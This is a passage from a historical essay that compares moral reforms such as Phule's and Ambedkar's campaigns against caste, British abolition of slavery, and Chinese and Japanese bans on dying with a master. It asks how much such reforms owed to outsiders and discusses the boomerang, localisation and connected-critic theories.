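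Phule came from Poona, in western India, and belonged to the Malis, a caste of gardeners whom Brahmans ranked as Shudras. According to the life sketch in the English edition of his *Slavery* (1991), he left school to work on the family farm, until a Muslim teacher and a Christian neighbour persuaded his father to let him return. At a Scottish mission school he met a Brahman who became a lifelong friend, and they both admired *Rights of Man*, Thomas Paine's defence of the French Revolution. Paine argued that the Creator had given everyone equal rights, and that a hereditary lawmaker was as absurd as a hereditary mathematician.

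According to *Mahatma Phule's Attitude to British Rule* (2021), a blog essay that cites Phule's own account, Brahmans who wanted to drive out the British had introduced him to Paine, hoping to convince him that all castes must unite against foreign rule. Phule studied Paine for himself and drifted away from the Brahmans. In 1848 another Brahman friend invited him to a wedding, where the bridegroom's relatives abused him for walking in the procession with people of higher caste. That August he opened a school for girls. His wife Savitribai, whom he had taught at home, became its teacher, and people threw stones at her on her way there. Phule did not need Paine to resent the insult at the wedding, but reading Paine the year before may have helped him see it as a wrong done to everyone of low caste.

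Phule published *Gulamgiri* (*Slavery*) in Marathi in 1873, eight years after the United States abolished slavery. In the dedication, he hoped his countrymen would take the Americans' "noble example as their guide" and free the Shudras from the Brahmans. According to The Caravan's *To the Presses* (2022), he wrote a preface in English to ask colonial officials for help, and an introduction in Marathi to tell non-Brahman readers how Western countries had abolished slavery. He also used foreign prestige in his *Introduction to 'Slavery'*, where he was sure that "wise English, French, German, American and other scholars" would agree with him about the Brahmans' religious books.

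The comparison with American slavery was partly accurate. In a passage that Round Table India reproduces, Phule wrote that Brahman law treated Shudras as "mere chattels", and that a Brahman could atone for killing one with the same penance as for killing a cat or a frog. But most Shudras had no owner who could sell them, so he had to explain what kept them enslaved. He argued that the Brahmans' ancestors had invaded from Iran, conquered the original inhabitants and then invented sacred books to keep them obedient. Because this obedience depended on belief, he considered mental slavery the worst kind, and he proposed a school for Shudras in every village, with no Brahman schoolmasters.

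In his account of Indian history, Phule cast the Brahmans as foreign conquerors, adapting a theory popular among European scholars that speakers of a language related to Greek and Latin had migrated into India. He treated the British as liberators. SabrangIndia's *Jyotiba Phule's Trenchant Critique of Caste* quotes him thanking Providence for sending British rulers to free the Shudras from bodily slavery. Historians no longer accept so simple a story of conquest. Phule also criticized the British at times, and in 1882 he told a government commission that officials neglected the peasants' schooling while spending much of the revenue on educating the higher classes.

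Phule opened his first school while slavery was still legal across the American South, so the American example cannot have started his campaign. He also had Indian sources for the idea that caste was wrong. He and his friends read Kabir, a medieval poet who mocked the Brahmans, and a Sanskrit tract against caste called the *Vajrasuchi*. Paine probably mattered most for the language of rights, which let Phule demand equal treatment as something a government owed. He took from America a name for the Shudras' condition, slavery, and proof that a country could end it. But he idealised the American example when he called the Americans' devotion to the cause "disinterested". Freeing the slaves had taken a civil war, and many Northern soldiers had not enlisted for that purpose.

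In 1990 a committee in Phule's home state had the book translated into English as a gift for Nelson Mandela, who was about to visit India. The committee also planned to give him B. R. Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste*.

### Ambedkar's debt to Dewey

Ambedkar, who counted Phule among his masters, belonged to a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. He chaired the committee that drafted independent India's constitution, which abolished untouchability in law. From 1913 to 1916 he studied at Columbia University in New York on a scholarship from the ruler of Baroda, an Indian princely state. John Dewey, the best-known American pragmatist of the time, taught him there. Pragmatists judge ideas by how well they help people deal with the problems they face.

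Scott Stroud, who has searched both men's papers, finds that Ambedkar attended three of Dewey's courses and owned at least 22 books by or about Dewey. Forward Press' *The like-mindedness of Dewey and Ambedkar* reviews the evidence. Student notes from the 1915–16 course name Ambedkar as a substitute note-taker for three days and record Dewey explaining the French revolutionary motto of liberty, equality and fraternity. In January 1917, in London, Ambedkar acquired Dewey's *Democracy and Education*, in which he marked the statement that democracy is "primarily a mode of associated living". Two years later, he used largely Dewey's words to tell a British committee on the Indian franchise that people form a community only by communicating and acting together, and to explain what caste destroyed.

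Ambedkar used the line about associated living again in *Annihilation of Caste*, a speech he wrote in 1936 for a group of high-caste reformers but never delivered. In it he also quoted Dewey's view that an enlightened society passes on only the achievements that make for a better future. Dewey was discussing education, but Ambedkar replaced a phrase about it with an ellipsis, so the passage became a reason for Hindus to discard the scriptures that upheld caste.

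Luis Cabrera (2023), reviewing Stroud's *The Evolution of Pragmatism in India* under the same title, finds Stroud's case for Dewey's influence persuasive. Pranav Kuttaiah, in the review *S.R. Stroud. The Evolution of Pragmatism in India*, calls it generous of Stroud to treat the close matches in wording as "echoing". A less generous reader would call some of them unacknowledged copying. Either way, shared sentences are much stronger evidence of influence than a general similarity of opinion.

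Dewey seems to have paid no attention to Ambedkar in return. Stroud has found no mention of him in Dewey's works or letters and no sign that the two corresponded, and he considers claims that Dewey read *Annihilation of Caste* very dubious. None of this weakens the case for Dewey's influence on Ambedkar. A more serious problem for that case is that nobody recorded what the young Ambedkar made of the lectures, and Kuttaiah points out that Stroud sometimes speculates about questions that "likely" occurred to Ambedkar. Kuttaiah also mentions a rival account by the sociologist Gail Omvedt, who placed Ambedkar in a much older Indian tradition of imagining a society without caste.

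Ambedkar's own statements conflict. When Dewey died in June 1952, Ambedkar wrote to his wife, "I owe all my intellectual life to him." In a 1954 radio broadcast quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), he summed up his social philosophy as liberty, equality and fraternity, but said he had derived it from "my Master, the Buddha", not from the French Revolution.

Neither statement is neutral. He wrote the letter within days of his teacher's death, when people tend to be generous. By 1954 he was preparing to become a Buddhist and to bring other untouchables with him, so he had a motive to give his philosophy an Indian origin. The three words plainly come from the French motto, which he had heard Dewey explain, but he may still have been right that he found what he meant by them in Buddhism. Roy had likewise adopted a foreign label, "Unitarian", while basing his case on texts his countrymen revered.

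Of Dewey's arguments, the most useful to Ambedkar was that equal votes do not make a democracy if people refuse to share a common life. It showed him why legal reform alone would not end caste. But he already knew from childhood that caste was unjust. At school he had to sit apart from the other pupils and could not touch the water tap. He would very probably have fought caste even if he had never gone to New York, though he would have argued against it differently.

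### Benezet, Cugoano and Equiano

British campaigners against slavery relied heavily on people born elsewhere. Britain is nonetheless the usual example of a society that corrected itself over slavery, because no foreign power forced Parliament to abolish the slave trade in 1807 or colonial slavery in 1833, and huge numbers of ordinary people signed petitions against a business that was making their country richer.

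Anthony Benezet, a French-born Quaker who taught school in Philadelphia, published *Some Historical Account of Guinea* in 1771. He used European traders' reports to show that West Africans lived in orderly societies and that the slave trade encouraged wars and kidnapping among them. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, drew on Benezet's work when he attacked slavery in 1774. In 1785 Thomas Clarkson, a young Cambridge graduate, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He knew almost nothing about the subject until he bought Benezet's book. He later wrote that he found almost all he wanted in it. He won the prize and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against slavery.

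Benezet is hard to classify as a foreigner. Pennsylvania was still a British colony when he published the book, but the United States was independent by the time Clarkson read it. Benezet had also taken some of his arguments from Scottish philosophers, so some of the ideas Clarkson got from him were originally British. Benezet's greatest contribution was the evidence about Africa. Clarkson could have found it in the travellers' books that Benezet had used, but he was in a hurry, and without a convenient summary he might have written a dull essay and become a clergyman instead of an abolitionist.

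Ottobah Cugoano was kidnapped from the Gold Coast as a boy and worked as a slave in Grenada before reaching England in 1772. In his *Thoughts and Sentiments* of 1787, he demanded an end to slavery itself, while the new abolition committee in London asked only for an end to the slave trade. He held that everyone in Britain shared responsibility for slavery unless they opposed it. He also proposed sending warships to the African coast to stop the slavers, which Britain began to do twenty years later.

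Olaudah Equiano bought his freedom in 1766 and settled in London. In 1783 he told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard and whose owners were claiming insurance for them. Equiano's autobiography of 1789 went through nine editions in five years, and he toured Britain and Ireland to sell it. The scholar Vincent Carretta has since found baptismal and naval records that give Equiano's birthplace as South Carolina, not Africa as he claimed. If the records are right, he must have taken his chapters on Africa and the Atlantic crossing from other people's accounts, but there is no serious doubt that he had been a slave.

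Many British campaigners had worked out for themselves that slavery was unjust, but Equiano and Cugoano could describe it from their own lives. Their example also disproved the planters' claim that Africans could not reason. Both men had lived in England for years when they wrote, and Equiano married an Englishwoman in 1792. By ordinary standards they were local reformers, even though the slave trade had brought them into British society by force.

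### Jamaica and the borders of British society

At Christmas 1831 perhaps 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 slaves joined a rising, the largest ever in a British colony. Its leader, Samuel Sharpe, was a slave and Baptist deacon who followed the antislavery campaign in British newspapers. He planned a strike for wages, but rebels burned plantations across the west of the island, and the army put down the rising. Fourteen white people died. Soldiers killed about 200 rebels, and the courts executed more than 300 people, including Sharpe. White mobs then destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels, and the missionary William Knibb returned to Britain to tell the public and Parliament what he had seen.

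Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in August 1833, twenty months after the rising began. Henry Taylor, a Colonial Office official who worked on the plans for emancipation, later called the rising an indirect death blow to slavery. After it, ministers had to consider how many soldiers they would need to hold the islands. But big risings in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not ended slavery. One difference this time was that Parliament reformed itself in 1832, abolishing many of the seats that had protected the planters and giving more of their opponents the vote. Petitions against slavery in 1833 carried well over a million signatures. The rising probably brought abolition forward by some years, but a mass campaign in Britain was already pressing for it.

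Whether the rebels count as outside pressure depends on who belonged to British society. They lived under the British crown, many belonged to churches that British missionaries had founded, and Parliament claimed the right to make laws for them. They could not vote, but neither could most people in Britain. If all this made them members of British society, the rising was internal pressure, and Britain's reform from within included an armed revolt by some of the people it was wronging.

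Parliament's authority also reached Bengal, so if British rule made the Jamaican rebels insiders, it should have made Bentinck an insider in Calcutta too. Jamaica elected no members of Parliament, so Parliament was an outside power there, as the Company was in Bengal. The island's white planters had their own elected assembly, which fought emancipation bitterly until London overruled it. From Jamaica, the Act of 1833 looks much like Bentinck's ban, except that some of the enslaved people had already risen against slavery.

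Seen from Britain, abolition looks more like self-correction. Many plantation owners lived there, British ships had carried the slaves and British shoppers bought the sugar, so the campaigners were attacking their own country's conduct. The usual model therefore fits Britons who gave up profiting from slavery, but not Jamaica's planters, whom Parliament forced to give up their slaves.

### Is a reform with borrowed ideas foreign?

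People who defend a custom often dismiss its local critics as mouthpieces for foreigners. Phule's opponents claimed that he was only repeating what Christian missionaries had said, and the minister who called Roy a British agent in 2025 made much the same charge. Uma Narayan, a philosopher who grew up in India, gives the best-known reply in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), where she answers critics who call feminists in India and other formerly colonised countries "Westernised".

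Narayan replies that as a child, long before she read any feminist theory, she saw how unhappy her mother was among her in-laws and heard her complain about it. In her view, Indian feminists are responding to what happens to women in India, such as murders over dowry, and do not need a Western book to notice it.

She also argues that people use the label selectively, since those who reject women's equality as Western are often happy to use Western technology and political institutions. The defenders of sati attacked Roy's circle for mixing with Europeans but were willing to appeal to a court in London. The Brahmans who gave Phule Paine's work likewise accepted an English radical when they could quote him against the British.

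Narayan also denies that equality and liberty belong to the West. Western governments proclaimed them while keeping slaves and colonies, and the people they excluded had to fight to be included. An essay on Round Table India makes a similar point about Ambedkar, calling the values of the French Revolution "world values" with roots in Buddhism as well. Cugoano's example supports this part of Narayan's case, since he demanded freedom for all slaves when most British abolitionists did not yet dare to.

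Narayan's reply convincingly answers the charge that a borrowed idea makes a reform illegitimate, but it does not settle whether the reform would have happened without the idea. An Indian movement can belong entirely to the Indians who built it and still have depended on a book from abroad. Her point about her mother suggests looking at what the reformers objected to before they met the foreign idea. Ambedkar had suffered from caste since childhood, so he can hardly have needed Dewey to oppose it. Clarkson had no such experience of slavery, and he might never have taken up the cause without Benezet.

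Contact with foreign ideas was also not enough to make someone a reformer. Radhakanta Deb, the leading defender of sati, knew English and helped run a college that taught European literature and science.

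## Customs of dying with a master or husband that ended without a foreign ruler

Before Bentinck banned sati, governments in China and Japan had restricted similar deaths at least three times, and no foreign state had asked them to. In 1464 a dying emperor of China's Ming dynasty ordered that no palace women die at his funeral. In 1663 Japan's military government forbade retainers to kill themselves when their lord died. In 1673 the Kangxi emperor of the Qing, China's Manchu dynasty, forbade servants to follow their masters in death.

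These deaths had much in common with sati. Elliott (1999), in *Manchu Widows and Ethnicity in Qing China*, notes that Chinese and Indian widows were both isolated, and that their husbands' families could gain money and prestige from their deaths. The beliefs behind the customs differed. A sati supposedly became pure in the fire and secured her husband's way to paradise. Confucians admired a widow who killed herself out of loyalty, but generally preferred her to stay alive and bring up her children. The Manchus thought the next world was much like this one, so a dead nobleman would need his wife, his servants and his horse.

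### The Confucian objection

The Chinese argument against these deaths was about two thousand years old by Kangxi's time. The early kings of the Shang dynasty had been buried with human victims. The *Liji*, a Confucian classic on ritual, tells of a widow and a steward who planned to bury living people with the dead master to nurse him. The master's brother told them that this was not proper ritual. He added that if the dead man did need nurses, his wife and his steward would be the best people for it, and they dropped the plan.

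Confucians also objected on grounds of filial duty, because the body was a gift from one's parents and choosing to die wronged them. They called this "treating life lightly". But they also praised loyalty, and from the fourteenth century the Chinese state regularly honoured faithful widows, including some who had killed themselves. A Confucian could therefore find support in the tradition for either side, much as Roy and his opponents did in Hindu scripture.

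### Yingzong's last order

The early Ming emperors followed the custom despite the old objection. Palace women died at the funeral of the dynasty's founder in 1398 and at those of his successors. Ten died in 1435 with the father of Yingzong, who inherited the throne at seven.

The official history of the dynasty records an early attempt to prevent such deaths in another branch of the family. Zhu Youdun, an imperial prince and playwright, had asked that his wives not follow him in death. When he died in 1439, a letter was sent in the young emperor's name instructing the prince's brother to respect this request. The prince's wife and six other women died anyway, and the court gave them titles of honour. In 1457, when Yingzong's half-brother and rival died, the minister Li Xian persuaded Yingzong to spare the dead man's former empress because she had two small daughters, but others in the household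 died.

Yingzong died in 1464 after a disastrous career in which the Mongols captured him and his half-brother took his throne. *Mongols capture the imperial concubines*, an enthusiast's history of the imperial tombs on mingtombs.eu, reports that one of his last acts was to rule that concubines should no longer die with an emperor. Chinese records give compassion as his reason. He may also have wanted to protect particular women or improve his reputation, but he had less to gain than most reformers because he would be dead when the order took effect.

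Only his son and the palace staff had to obey the order, and they did. The later Ming emperors are not known to have revived the custom, but the order did not outlast the dynasty, and the Manchu rulers who followed brought their own version of the custom. Elliott reports that when the Manchu emperor Shunzhi lost his favourite consort in 1660, in the same palace in Beijing, he is said to have ordered a number of maids and eunuchs to kill themselves.

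### Japan's ban of 1663

The Japanese called a retainer's suicide after his lord's death *junshi*. An imperial decree had forbidden it in 646, without lasting success. It flourished again in the seventeenth century, when the long civil wars were over and the Tokugawa family governed Japan as shoguns, or military rulers. The historian Yamamoto Hirofumi attributes this to the peace, because warriors who no longer had battles in which to risk their lives for a lord could still die when he did. Some of the retainers who killed themselves were swaggering misfits who used *junshi* to assert themselves, and some had been their lords' lovers.

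According to MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, transport and tourism, five vassals followed the custom and killed themselves after the shogun Iemitsu died in 1651. Two of them had been among his senior ministers.

Several lords then forbade *junshi* in their domains. Nabeshima Mitsushige did so in Saga, and Hoshina Masayuki in Aizu in 1661. Hoshina mattered most because he was Iemitsu's half-brother and chief adviser to the next shogun, the young Ietsuna. Historians usually credit him with the national ban of 1663. He was a keen student of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century Chinese Confucian, and the notice announcing the ban described *junshi* as wrong and useless.

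Hoshina's Confucian learning had come from abroad through books, and no Chinese government was pressing Japan to act on it. Christian missionaries had no part in the ban either. *Samurai laws*, a guide to the period on the travel site Tabi Samurai Japan, notes that the code Ietsuna issued to the lords in the same year prohibited Christianity.

The shogunate could not punish a retainer who had already killed himself, so it enforced its ban by holding his lord and the lord's heir responsible. A lord had to tell his men during his lifetime that they must not follow him in death. When Okudaira Tadamasa, lord of Utsunomiya, died in 1668, his retainer Sugiura killed himself. The shogunate executed Sugiura's two sons, moved Okudaira's heir to a distant domain, and cut the heir's assessed income from 110,000 to 90,000 *koku*, the measure of rice in which the government rated a lord's land.

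Punishing both the retainer's house and his lord's was a cruel way to save lives, but it addressed a motive for the custom. A retainer who died for his lord had expected to bring honour to both houses, but after 1668 he could expect to ruin them. Bentinck's regulation, by contrast, punished only people who had taken part in a sati or concealed it.

*Junshi* became very rare, though admiration for it survived. When Nabeshima Mitsushige died in 1700, his retainer Yamamoto Tsunetomo could not follow him in death and became a monk instead. *Hagakure*, a book drawn from Yamamoto's conversations, is famous for praising the samurai's readiness to die. In 1912 General Nogi Maresuke and his wife killed themselves on the day of the Meiji emperor's funeral. Some Japanese were appalled, but others later built a shrine to him.

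The shogunate had practical reasons for the ban, regardless of what Hoshina had read. *Junshi* deprived the state of experienced men just as an heir took over. It also expressed devotion to one lord, while a settled government needed retainers who would serve his house and then his son.

### Manchu masters and their servants

Among the Manchus, some people chose to die with a master or husband, while others were forced to. In 1603 their leader Nurhaci ordered four servant women to die with one of his consorts. When he died in 1626, his chief consort followed him. According to the official chronicle, she refused at first, until the princes told her they would not let her live. In *ヌルハチ大妃ウラ=ナラ氏〈殉死〉考略*, a study of her death, Masui (増井) suspects that Nurhaci's successor, Hong Taiji, had the story written to disgrace her. A chief wife who volunteered won great honour, while being forced to die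 was a fate for concubines and slaves.

Hong Taiji restricted the custom of following a husband in death in 1634. A favourite wife could still do so and be praised for it, but if she forced a maid to die in her place, she faced execution. Neglected wives and maids were forbidden to follow. If one did, officials would leave her body to the dogs and fine the husband's brothers for not stopping her. Courts enforced the law, though leniently. In 1642 a prince's widow was suspected of an offence because a maid had hanged herself a month after his death, and the judges reasoned that a willing servant would have died at once. The offence could carry the death penalty, but Elliott found that the widow was confined for three days without food.

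The state also rewarded men who followed their masters in death. After Hong Taiji died in 1643, two of his household officers killed themselves, and the government gave them higher ranks that their descendants inherited. Staying alive could be dangerous. Suksaha, an official, had hoped to die with the Shunzhi emperor in 1661 but gave up the idea because the emperor's will made him a regent. Six years later his rival Oboi had him put to death with more than a dozen of his relatives, on charges that included not following his master.

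It was as hard to tell whether these deaths were voluntary as it was with sati. The official biography of Fudari, a young guardsman, says he gave his life to follow Shunzhi. The Jesuit missionary François de Rougemont heard that the emperor's mother remarked that a young favourite, whom Masui identifies as Fudari, was still alive, and the next day sent two officials to his parents' house to strangle him with a bowstring. Masui thinks Fudari would have died of his own accord anyway, but this is difficult to know because, if Rougemont was right, he had only one day to decide.

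Zhu Pei, a Chinese official in Manchu service, objected to the custom, calling it an extreme case of superstition about the dead. He argued that when a master asked a slave to die, the slave might obey out of fear or gratitude, and that neither set a good example. Loving life and hating death was ordinary human feeling, he said, and a well-governed age should have no place for people who treated life lightly. This last argument used an old Confucian phrase, but his point about fear and gratitude went further. He accepted that a slave might sincerely agree to die but denied that this consent settled the matter, a point British officials in Bengal did not accept until 1829.

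The emperor approved the memorial and in 1673 forbade the bondservants of the imperial and princely households, and slaves in general, to follow their masters in death. The court record has only a single line on the ban, with no penalty. But he was in a good position to enforce it, because nearly all Manchus belonged to the Eight Banners, a military organisation that registered their households and paid their salaries. The Jesuits had noticed the custom, but they were at court only because the emperor allowed it and could not have forced him to act.

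The ban seems to have had some effect. An account of Ningguta, a frontier settlement in Manchuria, describes the custom around 1660. A man's family chose in advance which concubine would die with him. She dressed in her best clothes, the mistress of the house led the others in bowing to her and feasting her, and they strangled her with a bowstring. If she resisted, they killed her by force. Two later descriptions of Ningguta don't mention the custom, which Masui takes as a sign that the ban was working. This is weak evidence, since travellers leave out many things. Elliott cites the historian Evelyn Rawski's finding that servants continued to die at imperial funerals, so the emperor's own family may have been the last to comply.

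### Kangxi's edict on widows

The ban of 1673 did not protect wives. In 1688 the Ministry of Rites asked Kangxi to honour a widow in Shanxi province and others who had killed themselves. He refused, complaining that he had forbidden such deaths several times and that many women in the capital and the provinces were still dying. If the state honoured them, he reasoned, more would die. He ended the honours and prohibited the practice for everyone from princes to commoners, but a woman determined to die could still apply to the authorities and wait for the emperor's decision.

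Bentinck later made a similar complaint about the Company's rules of 1813. Kangxi could act on his more directly, because his government had been giving the awards. Elliott counted the widows whom the state honoured within the Eight Banners:

| Period | Honoured for dying with their husbands | Honoured for not remarrying |
|---|---|---|
| 1653–1661 | 92 | 142 |
| 1662–1722 | 101 | 1,669 |
| 1723–1735 | 5 | 1,223 |
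| 1736–1795 | 0 | 12,402 |

All but three of the 101 awards in Kangxi's reign came before 1681, so the state had almost stopped honouring these deaths before the edict of 1688. However, a woman could die without receiving an award, and officials were still reporting Manchu widow suicides in the 1750s. Later emperors repeated Kangxi's disapproval in 1728 and 1735, but in 1851 the same dynasty went back to approving of Chinese widows who killed themselves.

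Elliott doubts that moral insight was the main cause. The Chinese outnumbered the Manchus by at least a hundred to one, and the court did not want them to think of their rulers as barbarians. It first passed off Manchu widows' deaths as Confucian loyalty, then decided it was safer to discourage them. It also discouraged Chinese widow suicide, which hid the fact that the Manchu custom was the embarrassing one. The Manchus also had too few marriageable women, and in the 1720s the court was cutting young widows' pensions to make them remarry.

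His argument explains the treatment of widows better than it explains Zhu Pei's memorial, which attacked a Manchu custom openly and on moral grounds. But the court did choose which Chinese norms to adopt. In 1653 a Chinese official proposed that Manchu officials take 27 months' leave to mourn a parent, as Chinese officials had to, instead of one month. This request was as Confucian as Zhu Pei's, but it would have damaged Manchu careers, and the court turned it down.

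In Qing China, the morals of the conquered Chinese led their Manchu conquerors to ban the custom in 1673, whereas in Bengal a conqueror imposed the ban on the people it had conquered. Zhu Pei could not compel the emperor, so the Qing ban counts as self-correction by the Manchus even though the argument was Chinese. The Mongol case is similar. In 1578 the Tibetan lama who became known as the third Dalai Lama told Mongol leaders to stop killing wives, servants and horses for the dead and to give offerings to monks instead. A Chinese observer wrote in 1594 that the killing had greatly declined because the Mongols were such devout Buddhists. The lama threatened killers with death under religious law, but the Mongol rulers who had invited him would have had to carry out the sentence.

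### Possible, but how likely?

These cases show that such customs can end without a foreign ruler. In all three, people inside the state objected, a ruler listened, and the deaths became rarer or stopped, at least for a time. An Indian government could therefore, in principle, have banned sati as Bentinck did, and some Indian rulers had tried to do so within their own territories.

But the rulers had a much easier task than most reformers, because the victims belonged to the households of people who already obeyed the ruler. The same dynasty that could restrain its own nobles at a funeral failed to make Chinese parents give up footbinding.

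The customs also seem to have affected fewer people than sati, which had killed hundreds of women a year in Bengal. A few dozen women might die at a Ming emperor's funeral once in a generation, and few Japanese lords were followed in death by more than a handful of people. The Manchu figure is the least certain. Only 198 widows in the Eight Banners received honours for dying, but Masui thinks masters' families often forced slaves to die and that writers rarely mentioned it because it was commonplace and shameful.

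None of the rulers gave up much. The shogunate and the Qing court probably gained from their bans, and Yingzong gave up only having others follow him in death. A ruler who depends on income from a practice, as Brazil's governments depended on income from slave-grown coffee, has far more reason to ignore his critics.

These three successes are also weak evidence of how often societies correct themselves, because a search for domestic bans finds only the places that had them. An estimate would have to include the generations in which the same arguments failed. The *Liji* had condemned burying the living with the dead long before the Ming emperors did something very similar, and more than a thousand years passed between Japan's first ban on *junshi* and the one that worked. Until Yingzong, Ietsuna and Kangxi acted, critics could neither appeal to a higher authority nor make their rulers listen.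 A closed order would leave its critics in the same position, and it might take as long for a ruler to agree with them.

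## What outsiders contribute, and how to count it

Labelling a reform "internal" or "external" can record who decided on it, but not what the deciders needed from other people. The Ming, Tokugawa and Qing bans on people dying with their masters would all count as internal, because no foreign state pressed for them. But Hoshina Masayuki found his reasons in Chinese books, and the Manchu court took its best argument from a Chinese official. In Jaipur, conversely, a British agent pushed for the ban on sati with an argument that Hindu scholars had worked out in Calcutta. We therefore need to list separately the things outsiders can supply.

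| Input | What outsiders supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | An argument or method that local people can take over | The pledge against footbinding at Xiamen |
| Comparison and shame | Proof that others live differently, or the contempt of people whose respect matters | Kang Youwei's complaint about foreign ridicule |
| An audience | People who will listen when those in power at home will not | The British public that heard William Knibb on Jamaica |
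| Refuge | A place where a critic is safe | Kang's flight to Japan in 1898 |
| Money | Funds for a local campaign | Japanese support for Taiwan's natural-foot societies |
| Law | A rule that the outside power makes | Bentinck's regulation |
| Force | Soldiers, police or warships | The British raids on Brazilian ports |

Ideas last much longer than the other inputs. An audience has influence only while it is paying attention, and a navy only while it is present. Zhu Xi had been dead for more than 450 years when his admirer Hoshina helped to ban *junshi*, without anyone in China having to act.

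### The boomerang

In *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described how reformers can obtain several of these inputs in one campaign. They called the pattern a boomerang, as the campaign leaves the country and comes back with outside pressure behind it. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* sets out its stages. Local activists try to change a policy or practice, and someone, often their own government, blocks them. They ask international non-governmental organisations for help, and those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is blocking the change.

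One of Keck and Sikkink's main cases was Argentina under the military junta that seized power in 1976. Relatives of people the security forces abducted got almost nowhere in the courts. They took their evidence to Amnesty International and to the human rights commission of the Organization of American States, and the United States cut off military aid. Disappearances had become much rarer by 1980. By then the junta had also killed much of the opposition it was hunting, so foreign pressure may not fully explain the decline.

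Activists in a boomerang campaign already know what they want, but they have no one who can make their government listen. So they need an audience abroad, and then someone with money or force to use. A historian who asks only who decided the outcome may credit it to outsiders and overlook the activists who started the campaign.

The friends of the twelve-year-old widow at Gaya did something similar on a small scale when they informed the Company's police. Opponents of a reform can also take this route, as the defenders of sati did when they bypassed Bentinck and appealed to London. The end of the Brazilian slave trade doesn't fit the pattern, because no organised Brazilian movement had asked Britain to act.

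Foreign organisations sometimes start the campaign. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international groups that meet an obstacle in international policy and then start a campaign that runs through local partners and back to the international level. The protest would look much like the original boomerang, with local people demanding change and foreigners supporting them. Only the order of events can show whether the foreigners proposed the campaign or provided an audience for an existing one. In *Beyond the Boomerang* (2022), Pallas, Bloodgood and colleagues propose a broader theory to replace the 1998 model.

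### How local people refit foreign ideas

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya uses the term localisation for the process in which local actors actively construct foreign ideas until those ideas fit local beliefs and practices to a significant degree. He objects to two earlier explanations of why a society adopts a foreign norm, meaning a shared rule about proper conduct. Some scholars treated foreign campaigners as teachers and local resistance as backwardness. Others asked whether the foreign norm happened to match local beliefs, as if the match were fixed in advance, whereas Acharya thinks local people create it.

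He took the concept from historians of early Southeast Asia. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur had argued that local rulers sent for Hindu ideas of kingship, rather than receiving them from conquering armies or merchants. They did so because being a universal sovereign made a chief more impressive, and they kept their older belief that a ruler had exceptional spiritual energy of his own. Later historians thought van Leur credited the rulers with too much of the initiative. A gentler example is the Thai shrine where Buddhist deities stand beside the local spirits people had always worshipped.

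Acharya divides localisation into four stages. At first, people resist the foreign norm because they doubt it is useful and fear for their own institutions. Then some local actors, whom he calls insider proponents, begin to argue that it could strengthen those institutions. They need to be credible, and their neighbours must not see them as "stooges" of a foreign power. Next, they graft the norm onto a local one and prune whatever does not fit, while local practice also changes slightly to fit the norm. Finally, the mixture produces new institutions in which the local element is still easy to see, and which may win the local tradition more respect abroad.

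The pruning can be literal, as when Ambedkar cut a phrase about education when he quoted Dewey. An outsider can also work through an insider, as John Ludlow did with Jaipur's chief priest. Acharya would expect this to work better than a lecture from Ludlow.

Acharya tests the theory on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation founded in 1967. In the early 1990s it faced a proposal for a security body covering the wider Asia-Pacific, based on the European norm of "common security". ASEAN's members accepted a revised version, started formal security talks among themselves and gave ASEAN the central role in the new body. Later in the decade, some members tried to loosen the rule against interfering in one another's internal affairs, an idea they called "flexible engagement", but this produced only a few weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that local actors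 could fit the first norm to ASEAN's existing habits and use it to raise the organisation's standing, while the second threatened a rule central to its identity.

Self-interest explains the same two results about as well. A new security body gave ASEAN's governments more influence, while flexible engagement would have exposed them to criticism from their neighbours. Two proposals to one organisation are not enough to show whether the governments were protecting an identity or their own interests.

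Localisation also works best for changes milder than abolition. Acharya expects it when people think their customs are sound but need some addition from abroad. When a foreign norm would replace a local one altogether, he relies on Keck and Sikkink's comparison of two campaigns. The campaign against footbinding succeeded because Chinese reformers were already attacking the custom and wanted to raise women's status as part of strengthening the nation. The campaign against female circumcision in Kenya, which Acharya dates to the 1930s, failed because Kenyan nationalists considered the practice part of their culture and identity. Foreigners criticised the local custom in both countries, but their criticism helped an existing national movement only in China.

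This comparison leaves out much of what might have ended footbinding, such as marriage pledges and cheap factory thread. But the Kenyan case is still valuable because the campaign there failed, and historians of moral reform write about few failures. It suggests that foreign ideas and shame can make a custom harder to end if they turn it into a sign of loyalty.

### Walzer's local critic

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, goes further than Acharya and doubts that a critic needs foreign standards at all. In his 1985 lectures, *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, he attacks the common belief that we must detach ourselves from our own society before we can judge it. He compares the detached critic to an imperial judge in a backward colony, who applies universal principles and whose only interest in the place is bringing it to justice. The judge may even be a native who studied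 in Paris or Oxford and would rather have stayed there.

Walzer prefers the "connected critic", who argues with his fellows as one of them and sometimes takes serious risks to do it. Such a critic may have studied abroad, but he tries to tie what he learned there to the local culture. Gandhi and George Orwell are two of Walzer's examples. Roy would fit the description well, at least when he argued about Manu and the Bhagavad Gita.

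Walzer argues that a society's own principles will always give the connected critic grounds for criticism. No ruling class can admit that it rules for its own benefit, so it claims to serve everyone, and its writers and priests develop that claim into principles. To be convincing, the principles have to offer something to the people at the bottom, so they set standards that the rulers cannot meet. When the French middle classes proclaimed equality, they meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. Socialists later used the same word to ask how a man sleeping under a bridge was anybody's equal.

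He also thinks that moral progress, where we can recognise it, comes mostly from "the inclusion under the old principles of previously excluded men and women", and seldom from discovering new principles. Roy's defence of women in his second dialogue on sati supports this. He accepted the virtues his opponents valued, such as resolution and self-control, and argued that women had them too.

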